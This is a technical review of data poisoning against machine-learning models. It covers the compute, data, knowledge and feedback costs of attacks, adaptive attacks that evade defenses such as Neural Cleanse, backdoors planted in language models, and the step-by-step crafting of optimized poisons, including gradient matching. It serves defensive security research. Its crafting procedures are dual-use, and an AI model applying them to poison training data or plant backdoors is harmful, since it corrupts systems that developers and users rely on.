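# Cheap and adaptive data poisoning: what attacks on training data cost, and how they respond to defenses

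## What data poisoning is, and what "cheap" and "adaptive" mean

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes or adds training examples to make a machine-learning model behave as they want. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a model that is already trained, for instance by sticking a printed pattern on a stop sign so that a car's vision system misreads it.

Attackers can poison training data because developers collect it from places they do not control. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a passive method, leaving corrupted material on the web for a data-harvesting bot to collect, and an active one, sending it directly to a system that learns from its users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users in 2016. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with a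 word list and almost no computing power could make the SpamBayes filter give legitimate email a higher spam score. The attacker would send spam filled with words from legitimate email, and the filter would then be trained on those messages.

### How altered examples change a model

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) explains data poisoning with a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and parrots. The classifier has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training photograph, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of photographs. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that would raise the loss fastest, so the program moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It repeats this many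 thousands of times, and each photograph has a small effect on the parameters.

Suppose poisons make up a share $p$ of the data. The average gradient is then

$$(1-p)\,g_{\text{clean}} + p\,g_{\text{poison}}.$$

Without poisons, the parameters settle roughly where the gradients of the clean examples cancel out and $g_{\text{clean}}$ is zero. Poisons move the parameters away from that point until the clean and poison terms cancel each other. An attacker with a small $p$ therefore needs poisons with large gradients, or with gradients that point in exactly the useful direction. Real networks do not settle this neatly, and finding where the parameters end up takes a full training run, which is the main reason optimized poisons need so much computation.

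Clean examples also counteract poisoned ones only where the two conflict. Deep networks have spare capacity, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which they fitted completely random labels with zero training error. A network can thus learn a strange rule about a few images and still classify the rest correctly. An owner who checks only its overall accuracy will see nothing wrong.

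### What attackers want, and what they have to work with

Attackers pursue three goals. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to fail in general. For example, swapping the labels on some photographs of dogs and parrots skews the boundary between the classes and raises the error rate on new photographs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular black dog a parrot and otherwise work normally. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, to a few training images and labels them all "parrot", so that the trained classifier labels any dog with a yellow sticker a parrot. In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this on traffic signs with a classifier that read a stop sign bearing a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

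Clean-label poisons avoid mislabeled images, such as a dog labeled "parrot", that a person looking through the training data would notice. The attacker takes a correctly labeled parrot photograph and changes the pixels too slightly for a human checker to see. One technique, feature collision, chooses the changes so that the network's internal representation of the parrot is close to that of the black dog. Training then teaches the network to classify images with representations in that region as parrots, including the dog.

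Whether this works depends on how the victim trains. Some victims train from scratch, starting from random parameters. Others fine-tune: they download a pretrained model and continue training it on a smaller dataset, often adjusting only the last layer. Feature collision suits fine-tuning with the rest of the network frozen. If the victim updates the layers that produce the representation, the parrot and the dog drift apart again and the attack fails. (Victims can also hand the whole training job to an outside company, but a malicious trainer can tamper with far more than the data.)

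Attackers also differ in how much they know about the victim. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this, such as the model's architecture. A black-box attacker is supposed to know none of it, and typically crafts poisons on a surrogate model in the hope that they will work on the victim's model too. However, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), points out that most transfer attacks described as black-box assume partial knowledge of the training data or the model.

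*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the assumptions matter. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model (the white-box setting) because attacks made through surrogate models perform far worse. The attacker could add 500 clean-label poisons, equal to 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. The attack was gradient matching, which crafts poisons whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal. They tried to make the model misclassify 100 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per combination. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that gave the attacker the desired answer, was about 79%, but results varied widely. Every trial succeeded in 59% of the combinations, while fewer than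 four in ten trials succeeded in 17% of them.

### How defenders respond

Most defenses fall into four families. Data filtering, also called sanitization, removes suspicious examples before or during training, on the assumption that a poisoned example must differ from its neighbors to have any effect. Robust training changes the learning procedure so that a few examples cannot change the model much, for instance by capping the size of each example's gradient. Model inspection searches the trained network for signs of tampering, such as a small pattern that makes it classify any image of a dog as a parrot. Certified defenses come with a proof that no attack using up to a stated amount of poison can change a given prediction.

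Cinà and colleagues instead sort more than 70 defenses into six families, and treat certification as a property that a few of them have.

### Four costs to the attacker

An attack can be cheap in one respect and ruinous in another, so it helps to keep four costs apart.

The most obvious resource an attack uses is computation, which researchers usually count in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Pasting a fixed sticker onto images takes almost no computation or knowledge of the model, and Cinà and colleagues consider such attacks practical for people short of time or resources. However, both human checkers and automatic defenses can spot a repeated sticker. In 2021 Doan and colleagues avoided this problem with LIRA, a generator that gives each poisoned image its own invisible trigger, but fitting the generator requires solving a demanding optimization problem.

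Another cost is the data that the attacker must control. Availability attacks perturb training images so that a model trained on them becomes useless. According to *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), existing availability attacks usually have to alter 100% of the training set. One of them, CUDA, distorts the images of each class with randomly generated filters. It takes little computation because there is little to optimize, but it still has this heavy data requirement. Few outsiders could mount such an attack, but someone who owns the data could. For a related method, Goldblum and colleagues mention that a social media company might perturb its users' pictures before publishing them so that competitors cannot train on them.

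Published success rates tend not to reflect how much an attacker must know about the victim. The attack that Xu and colleagues tested poisons only 1% of the data, but the attacker has to know the victim's clean training set, architecture and training scheme. An outsider may be unable to buy that information.

The last cost is feedback, meaning whatever the attacker can observe of the victim's response. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in Kimi-K2.5, a language model with a trillion parameters, using two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones. The attack went through a commercial-style interface that accepted training data and returned a fine-tuned model to query, without showing its weights or gradients. Choosing the two examples took 200 complete rounds of fine-tuning and testing. The chosen pair reached 72% attack success, against an average of 16%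 for random pairs. The attack therefore needed very little poison but a lot of feedback, and it assumes an attacker who can rerun the victim's fine-tuning at will. The four costs are not fully independent, because every round also uses computation, and an attacker who cannot observe the victim may be able to spend GPU-hours rehearsing on a copy instead.

### Two kinds of adaptive attack

An adaptive attack takes the defense into account, and there are two quite different ways to do that.

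A defense-aware attacker knows the defense and designs the attack in advance to get past it. Cinà and colleagues write that such an attacker usually finds an essential component of the defense, such as a threshold, and designs the poisons to stay under it. For example, the defense Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the finished model. An attacker who knows this can make the reconstruction harder by adding some images that carry the trigger but have correct labels. The attacker does all of this design work before releasing the poisoned data and needs no feedback afterward.

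A feedback-driven attacker, who may not know what the defense is, watches how the model or the data filter responds and revises the poisons. The feedback can arrive during a training run, if the victim's model learns continuously from a data stream. Goldblum and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which the attacker intercepts such a stream and treats the choice of each alteration as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. Feedback can also arrive between runs, as in the 200 rounds of Muhamed and colleagues. PoisonRec, an attack on recommender systems by Song and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to refine fake user activity based on how the recommender responds.

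An attacker who designs against a known defense needs to learn about that defense only once, while an attacker who learns from responses needs repeated access. Someone who plants images on the web and waits for a crawler may never get a response.

Published terminology blurs this distinction. Zhao and colleagues list PoisonRec under "dynamic attacks" together with backdoors whose trigger varies between inputs. A varying trigger can evade a defense built to find one fixed pattern, but the attacker doesn't have to learn anything from the victim to vary it, so these backdoors are defense-aware at most.

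### Who is asking for cheaper and more adaptive attacks

The call comes from surveys of the field. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Cinà and colleagues concluded in 2022 that directly optimizing poisons took too much computation against modern deep networks. They also expected optimized poisons to be more effective and harder to detect, so the attacks most worth testing against were the least practical for researchers to run.

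Their other complaint was the shortage of adaptive tests. The survey lists only four adaptive attacks that broke published defenses. Three of them are backdoor attacks, and all three break the same defense, Neural Cleanse. Meanwhile, researchers had tried around fifty defenses against simple patch triggers like the yellow sticker. In the shorter companion article, Cinà and colleagues call existing knowledge of the limits of defenses "rather narrow".

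Three years later, Zhao and colleagues made similar requests. They observe that many effective attacks need either extensive computation or large-scale changes to the training data, and they ask for more efficient ones. The remedy they spell out is to use less poisoned data, which does not by itself reduce computation. Elsewhere they propose that every evaluation report computational overhead as a standard measure, alongside success rate and stealth. They also ask for poisoning attacks that "evolve alongside model updates" to remain undetected. That could describe either kind of adaptivity, depending on whether the attacker predicts the updates or observes them.

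Security researchers want better attacks because testing a defense only on weak ones shows little about how strong it is. The defense may stop them only because they are weak. For example, Muhamed and colleagues tested three backdoor tasks on an eight-billion-parameter language model. They kept the number of poisoned examples fixed for each task and changed only which examples they used. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. A defender who drew the poisons at random, as is common practice, could easily measure a success rate near the bottom of that range and feel safe.

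An attack used for testing should be cheap, meaning that it needs little compute, because a useful test has to run many times across models, datasets and defense settings. Few groups can do that with an attack that occupies a roomful of processors. The attack should also be adaptive, because real attackers can read the public papers that describe defenses. Relying on attackers not to know the defense is security by obscurity, which Cinà and colleagues accept only as an extra layer of protection.

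Only some defenses published in 2026 are tested against attackers who know the defense. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes such tests, as does *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), on models that summarize text. In both cases the people who built the defense also designed the attacks on it, and a determined outsider might well do better. *SAGE* (2026) presents a filter that compares training images with a small set of verified examples, but does not test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Its discussion says an attacker could try to evade the filter by making poisons look less like the verified poisons or more like the verified clean images. It gives reasons why both would be difficult and leaves the experiments to future work.

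## Why optimized poisons need so much computation

An attacker who optimizes a poison changes it many times, and the direct way to learn the effect of each change is to repeat the full training run.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem bilevel optimization, because an outer problem (choosing the poisons) contains an inner one (training the model). Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, state it in a form that simplifies to

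$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(\Delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

The part after "subject to" describes ordinary training. The victim has $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The attacker adds a change $\Delta_i$ to example $i$. This change is zero for every example outside the attacker's control, and small for clean-label poisons. The victim looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $\ell$. The result is $\theta^*(\Delta)$, a function of $\Delta$ because different poisons lead to different parameters.

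The part before "subject to" is the attacker's problem. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants, such as labeling one particular black dog a parrot. (In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker instead tries to make the loss on clean examples as large as possible.)

The attacker controls only $\Delta$, which affects the adversarial loss only through the trained parameters $\theta^*$. To improve a poison by following a gradient, the attacker therefore needs the derivative of $\theta^*$ with respect to $\Delta$. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes capturing this dependence as the main challenge in optimizing poisons.

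### A case with an exact formula

For very simple models the derivative is easy to find. Suppose a model predicts $y=\theta x$, with a single parameter, and the victim fits it by least squares. Training then has an exact solution:

$$\theta^*=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

If the squared inputs, including the poison's, sum to 10 and the poison is at $x=1$, its label appears once in the numerator, multiplied by 1, so raising the label by 1 raises the parameter by 0.1. An attacker who wants to raise the prediction at $x=5$ by 1 needs to raise the parameter by 0.2, and can calculate without a training run that this means raising the poison's label by 2.

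Both numbers in that fraction have counterparts in more complicated models. The 1 measures how strongly the poison's label pulls on the parameter. The 10 is the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. When the curvature is high, the rest of the data holds the parameter firmly in place.

With $p$ parameters, the curvature becomes a table of $p\times p$ numbers called the Hessian, $H$, and dividing by 10 becomes multiplying by the inverse of $H$:

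$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\Delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\Delta}.$$

The gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum. If the attacker changes the poison slightly, the gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero, and the parameters must shift just enough to make it zero again. Implicit differentiation uses this condition to find the shift without solving the training problem again.

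The method has several problems with deep networks. Even a small digit-recognizing network with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. The Hessian may also have no inverse, because some combinations of parameters can change without affecting the loss. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient never reaches zero. Training can also end at many different points, depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples, so for an outside attacker $\theta^*(\Delta)$ is not a single function.

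### Support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied implicit differentiation to a model that suits it well, the support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its training problem is convex, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Only examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it affect the boundary, and the matrix that the attacker must invert covers only those exactly on the margin.

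The attack begins by copying an example from one class and giving it the other class's label. It then retrains the machine with the poison included, computes how the loss on a separate validation set would change if the poison moved, and moves the poison a small step in the most damaging direction. It repeats this until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the formula for the change in loss holds only while no example moves onto or off the margin. With small steps, retraining also takes little computation, because an incremental method can update the previous solution instead of starting over.

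Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poisoned images came to look more like the class they were labeled as; the lower part of a 7, for example, straightened to look more like a 1. The attacker knew the training data, which Biggio and colleagues acknowledge is generally unrealistic.

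### Running training backward

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explained why the approach does not extend to neural networks. Computing and inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to $p^3$, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the time by eight. An attacker can avoid computing the whole matrix by using only its products with vectors, which take much less computation, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a minimum to good numerical accuracy.

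Their alternative replaces the minimum with the parameters the model has after $T$ steps of gradient descent. Each step is an explicit calculation that a computer can differentiate. Unrolling applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first to compute how the poison affects the final parameters.

The backward calculation needs the parameters from every step, and storing $T$ copies of a large network takes a lot of memory. Back-gradient descent avoids storing them by running the training updates in reverse to recompute earlier parameters. The method came from research on tuning training settings, where *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) reports that the method cut memory use by a factor of 200 for one common setting of momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of each previous step. Plain gradient descent is harder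 to reverse. Each original step used the gradient at the earlier parameters, but the 2017 algorithm undoes it with the gradient at the later ones, so the reversal is only approximate.

Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 unrolled steps, all on small models. They used 200 for a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. With 100 training emails and poisons making up 15% of the data, the attack pushed the error of two linear spam filters up to 30% and that of the network up to 25%.

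The attack did much worse on a deep network. The researchers trained the 450,000-parameter digit classifier on 1,000 images of three digits plus ten poisons, which raised its error only slightly. In the same setting, the attack raised the error of logistic regression, a linear model, from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to poisoning, but noted that they had not tested this extensively. The effect may equally have been small because the attack was too weak.

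### MetaPoison looks two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, cut the unrolling to two steps. The attacker starts from some parameters $\theta_0$, takes two ordinary training steps on data that includes the poisons, and asks how the poisons should change to lower the adversarial loss at the point reached:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta;\theta_1),$$

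$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\beta\nabla_\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of a training step and $\beta$ the size of a change to the poisons. Unrolling the victim's whole training run would take on the order of 100,000 steps. Huang and colleagues argue that most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps and that numerical errors accumulate in longer calculations. They also expected a long unrolling to overfit to the random details of one training run.

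Fitting the poisons too closely to one training run is a problem because the attacker does not know which run the victim will get. The victim's network starts from random parameters and trains on the poisons again in every epoch (one pass through the training set). Early on, it can barely tell a dog from a parrot, and by the twentieth epoch it classifies most images correctly. The same poison pushes its parameters in different directions at these two stages. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate model worked on that network at that epoch but failed on newly initialized networks.

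The attack therefore uses 24 surrogates at staggered stages of training, each one epoch further along than the last. In each of 60 outer steps, it simulates two training steps from each surrogate, averages the 24 adversarial losses and updates the poisons once. It then trains every surrogate for another epoch. A surrogate that reaches the end of the range restarts with new random parameters, so the attack keeps optimizing the poisons against new networks.

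This was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks that the victim trains from scratch, so the failure in 2017 did not prove that deep networks are safe.

### Counting the cost

Huang and colleagues count the work per poison as

$$2\times 2\times 60\times 24=5{,}760$$

forward-and-backward passes. (A forward pass runs the network on an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient.) The factors are the two look-ahead steps, a doubling for differentiating back through them, the 60 outer steps and the 24 surrogates. Crafting 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about 6 GPU-hours, or 5 with surrogates that someone had already trained.

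Geiping and colleagues, a team that included everyone who had worked on MetaPoison, later gave a larger figure:

$$3\times 2\times 60\times 24+253=8{,}893$$

epochs of training. The 3 replaces the first 2 because they include the extra epoch that each surrogate trains between updates. The 253 is for bringing the surrogates to their staggered starting points, which Huang and colleagues had left out as a one-time expense. That number is a slip, since $0+1+\dots+23$ is 276, but correcting it raises the total by only about a quarter of a percent. The formula also doubles the extra epoch even though the attack never differentiates through it. Without that doubling the total would be roughly 7,500.

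The choice of unit matters more than any of these corrections, because "5,760 passes per poison" leaves out the work on clean images. Each look-ahead is only two steps long, but the attack repeats it on batch after batch until it has gone through the whole dataset. Every clean image therefore gets as many passes as every poison, and 5,760 passes per poison amount to 5,760 epochs.

This makes one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons misleading. They say MetaPoison needs about as much computation as an earlier feature-collision attack, which took 12,000 passes per poison, but feature collision doesn't have to process the rest of the training set.

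The victims in these experiments trained for 200 epochs, so by Geiping and colleagues' count one MetaPoison attack takes as much computation as about 45 complete training runs. The computation grows with the number of images in the victim's dataset, because each epoch covers all of them. With ten times as many images of the same size, 6 GPU-hours would become about 60. Larger images and larger networks make every pass slower, and a larger network also needs more memory for the unrolled steps. Using fewer poisons saves little, because the clean images still need processing. Geiping and colleagues judged that MetaPoison would need too much computation for a dataset as large as ImageNet, and used gradient matching instead.

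Six GPU-hours would not stop an attacker who has one target, but the computing time adds up quickly in testing. Crafting one set of MetaPoison poisons for each of the 900 combinations that Xu and colleagues tried would take about 5,400 GPU-hours, or more than seven months on a single GPU.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) returns to the full calculation that MetaPoison avoided. The usual software for computing gradients stores the intermediate results of every operation, which would take terabytes for an entire training run, even on MNIST. Storing only the parameters and other training state after each step takes far less memory, but still too much for large models.

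Their algorithm, REPLAY, keeps a few of these saved states and recreates the others as needed by rerunning parts of training. They fix every random choice so that a rerun gives exactly the same result. Storing more states reduces the amount of training that must be rerun. For a run with 1,024 states, REPLAY can store at most 20 at a time and redo the equivalent of ten training runs, or store at most 64 and redo two. Differentiating through a training step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. This whole process produces one exact gradient for one update of the poisons, and the updates have to happen one after another.

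Exact gradients were useless on standard training routines, where they were often infinite. A tiny change to the data could greatly change how training went. Engstrom and colleagues made the process smoother by changing the network, for instance by dividing the output of its last layer by ten. They then let the attacker alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), along with their labels. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same rules.

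An attacker cannot make the victim use the smoother network, so the finished poisons were also inserted into the training set of a standard one, whose accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attacker still knew the training images and most of the training procedure, but the result suggests that earlier indiscriminate attacks on deep networks did little damage largely because their poisons were poorly optimized.

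### Faster solvers in 2026

Some new attacks still retrain the model from scratch before every update of the poisons. The algorithm in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) does this, but it saves some computation by updating a batch of poisons at once.

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) returned to implicit differentiation but replaced the Hessian with KFAC, an existing approximation that takes less computation. A hypergradient is the gradient of the outer problem, which here measures how changes to the poisons affect the attacker's goal. KFAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its exact curvature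 matrix has a trillion entries. KFAC replaces that matrix with two matrices of a million entries each, which a computer can invert quickly.

Liao and colleagues replaced the Hessian with KFAC in TGDA, an indiscriminate attack from 2022. They also ran BOME, a first-order method, which means it never computes second derivatives. BOME optimizes the parameters along with the poisons, under a constraint that keeps the parameters' training loss close to the lowest achievable, so it doesn't have to compute how the best parameters move when the poisons change. Poisons made up 3% of the data in each test.

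| Victim model and data | TGDA with Hessian | TGDA with KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 points, 0.7 hours | 5.4 points, 0.4 hours | 2.2 points, 0.4 hours |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 1.5 points, 7.3 hours | 4.0 points, 3.2 hours | 1.6 points, 3.0 hours |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 points, 21.5 hours | 3.4 points, 6.2 hours | 2.2 points, 5.9 hours |

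The points are percentage points of accuracy lost. KFAC made the attack on the convolutional network more than three times as fast and also more damaging. BOME was slightly faster but did less damage. Still, six hours is a long time to lower a small network's accuracy by 3.4 points, especially when it started at only 64%. Engstrom and colleagues did far more damage while poisoning a slightly smaller share of the data, though on a different network and training routine. Liao and colleagues also ran KFAC on BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters, but they used it there to clean up mislabeled data, and their poisoning tests were small.

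The goal of another experiment was to alter CIFAR-10 images so that models could not learn from them. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, reached 92% accuracy on clean data and 42% on images altered with the KFAC method, which took 3.8 hours to produce them. Error minimization, a simpler technique that does not solve the bilevel problem at all, was faster and more effective, lowering accuracy to 33% in under half an hour.

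Solvers with strong mathematical guarantees are still further from being usable for deep learning. Solla and Royset (2026) prove in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* that their method converges when the inner problem is convex. The proof covers support vector machines and logistic regression but not deep networks.

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) applied a first-order method in the style of BOME to world models, which predict what will happen next so that a robot or other agent can plan. They considered it intractable to optimize the poisons directly through the victim's fine-tuning, so they split the problem in two. They first used the first-order method to search for a harmful world model that stays close to the real dynamics, without touching any training data. They then used gradient matching to craft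 poisons that push the victim's model toward the harmful one. Altering a small fraction of the fine-tuning data caused large drops in performance on simulated control tasks, mostly in tests where the attacker knew the victim's model and its starting parameters.

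## Shortcuts that make poison crafting cheaper

Attackers save the most computation by leaving the inner problem unsolved. They look for a property of the poisons that should push training the right way and that they can measure on one fixed model or on the data alone, without predicting where training on the poisons will end. Crafting then becomes an ordinary optimization problem, but the property may be a poor guide to what training actually does.

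### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, aimed at victims who fine-tune only the last layer. Write $f(x)$ for the network's representation of an image $x$, meaning the list of numbers that the last layer uses to choose a class. The attacker has a target $t$ (the black dog) and a base image $b$ (a parrot), and looks for the poison

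$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison's representation toward the dog's. The second keeps its pixels close to the parrot's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term. The program alternates between a gradient step on the first term and a small step back toward the original parrot image.

This formula replaces the trained parameters $\theta^*(\Delta)$ with a network the attacker already has, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through that network instead of a training run. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data either, but does need to know $f$.

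If the victim freezes $f$, the poison stays almost exactly where the dog is in feature space. The last layer is a linear classifier, so when training moves its boundary to put the poison among the parrots, the dog is classified as a parrot too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the InceptionV3 network, retraining its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They added one poison to 1,800 clean images and repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets. The attack succeeded every time, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The setup made success easier because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always classify the poison as labeled. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not possible in general.

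When the victim retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poison failed. The decision boundary hardly moved, but the early layers changed until the network again grouped the poison, an altered frog image, with the other frogs, while the target, an airplane, stayed with the airplanes. The altered pixels had exploited a flaw in the early layers, and training on the poison with its correct label corrected that flaw.

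They worked around this by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image, at up to 30% opacity, and using about 50 poisons made from different bases. This made it harder for the network to separate the target from all of them at once, and the attack caused it to classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. This method takes many more poisons, and a careful observer might notice the faint bird in the images.

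That victim still started from pretrained weights. A victim that trains from scratch is harder to attack because its network doesn't start with the representation the attacker matched. The network develops its own representation while training on the correctly labeled poisons from the first epoch.

### Surrounding the target

A poison that collides with the target in one network may not do so in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with an attack called Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target's representation with several poisons. If a linear classifier gives all the poisons the same label, it must give that label to every point in the region they enclose. The target therefore only has to lie inside that region, which is easier to arrange across several surrogate models than an exact collision.

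The attack has to find the poisons and also a set of weights that expresses the target as a mixture of them. With 18 surrogates, making five poisons took about 17 GPU-hours, and the search for the weights accounted for about 15 of those. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, removed that search by making all the weights equal. For $k$ poisons and $m$ surrogates, their attack minimizes

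$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

while keeping each poison $x_j$ close to its base image. The fraction measures how far the target lies from the average of the poisons in surrogate $i$. Dividing by the size of the target's representation stops one surrogate from dominating the sum.

Crafting time fell from 1,002 minutes to 47, and the attack also became more successful. Convex Polytope's objective doesn't push the target further in once it has crossed the edge of the enclosed region, so the target tends to stay near the edge, where a slightly different network can leave it outside. Equal weights pull the target to the center. The gap was wider for victims who fine-tuned every layer. Crafting then took 15 minutes instead of 1,180, and the average success rate was about 18 percentage points higher.

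These results are for an attacker who can train surrogates on the same data as the victim's pretrained network. When Aghakhani and colleagues used surrogates trained on entirely different images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and Bullseye Polytope was barely more effective than its predecessor.

Other assumptions in these experiments were just as favorable to the attacker. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original tests and then changed them one component at a time. When victims used the most common training algorithm for image networks and randomly flipped and cropped their training images, as most developers do, Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 19%. Some of the supposedly clean-label poisons were visibly damaged, including a cat that was no longer recognizable.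 The two attacks had also never been compared fairly, because one had a hard limit on pixel changes and the other only a penalty for them.

### Gradient matching

Training from scratch changes the representation completely, but every training run still moves the parameters by following gradients. Geiping and colleagues built their attack on this. If an attacker could add the black dog itself to the training set with the label "parrot", every training step on that example would lower the adversarial loss. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter real parrots so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the mislabeled dog's. The attack minimizes

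$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|},$$

$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\qquad g_{\text{poison}}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where $P$ is the number of poisons. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack ignores the length of the gradients because it varies too much over a training run to match.

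The attacker starts with one trained network, which can be a free download, and never updates it. The poisons begin as ordinary training images that already have the label the attacker wants for the target, with small random changes added. In each of 250 steps, the program shifts, crops and flips the poisons at random, as a victim might, then computes $\mathcal{B}$, adjusts the pixels to lower it, and cuts back any pixel change that exceeds a fixed limit. The attacker runs this procedure from eight random starting points and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

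In the bilevel problem, gradient matching replaces the result of training with the direction of a single training step. It saves compute mostly by leaving out the clean images. Eight runs of 250 steps make 2,000 passes over the poisons. If poisons are 1% of the dataset, that is as many images as 20 ordinary epochs, though each pass takes more work than usual because the program has to differentiate a gradient. MetaPoison needs the equivalent of thousands of epochs. The compute required for gradient matching also grows with the number of poisons, regardless of the dataset's size. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, crafting took less than four GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days, at least 3,000 times as long.

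#### Why matching one step might be enough

Geiping and colleagues support the method with an argument about gradient descent. Suppose the victim's training gradient at some step is $g$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ is the angle between $g$ and the adversarial gradient. If a constant $K$ limits how quickly the adversarial gradient can change, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\cos\gamma+\alpha^2K\|g\|^2.$$

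The middle term lowers the adversarial loss whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees. The last term accounts for changes in the adversarial gradient during the step, and it shrinks faster than the middle term as $\alpha$ gets smaller. With small enough steps, a victim who is only trying to lower the training loss therefore also lowers the attacker's loss. If the cosine stays above a fixed positive value from some point on, the adversarial gradient goes to zero, so training settles at a point that is stationary for the attacker's objective too.

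The strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned for almost all of training. The attack aligns them only at the one set of parameters it was given, and the victim starts training from different parameters. Also, $g$ is the gradient of the full training loss, but the attack controls only the poisons' share of it, and the clean images' share may point in the opposite direction. Finally, the adversarial loss isn't necessarily low at a stationary point.

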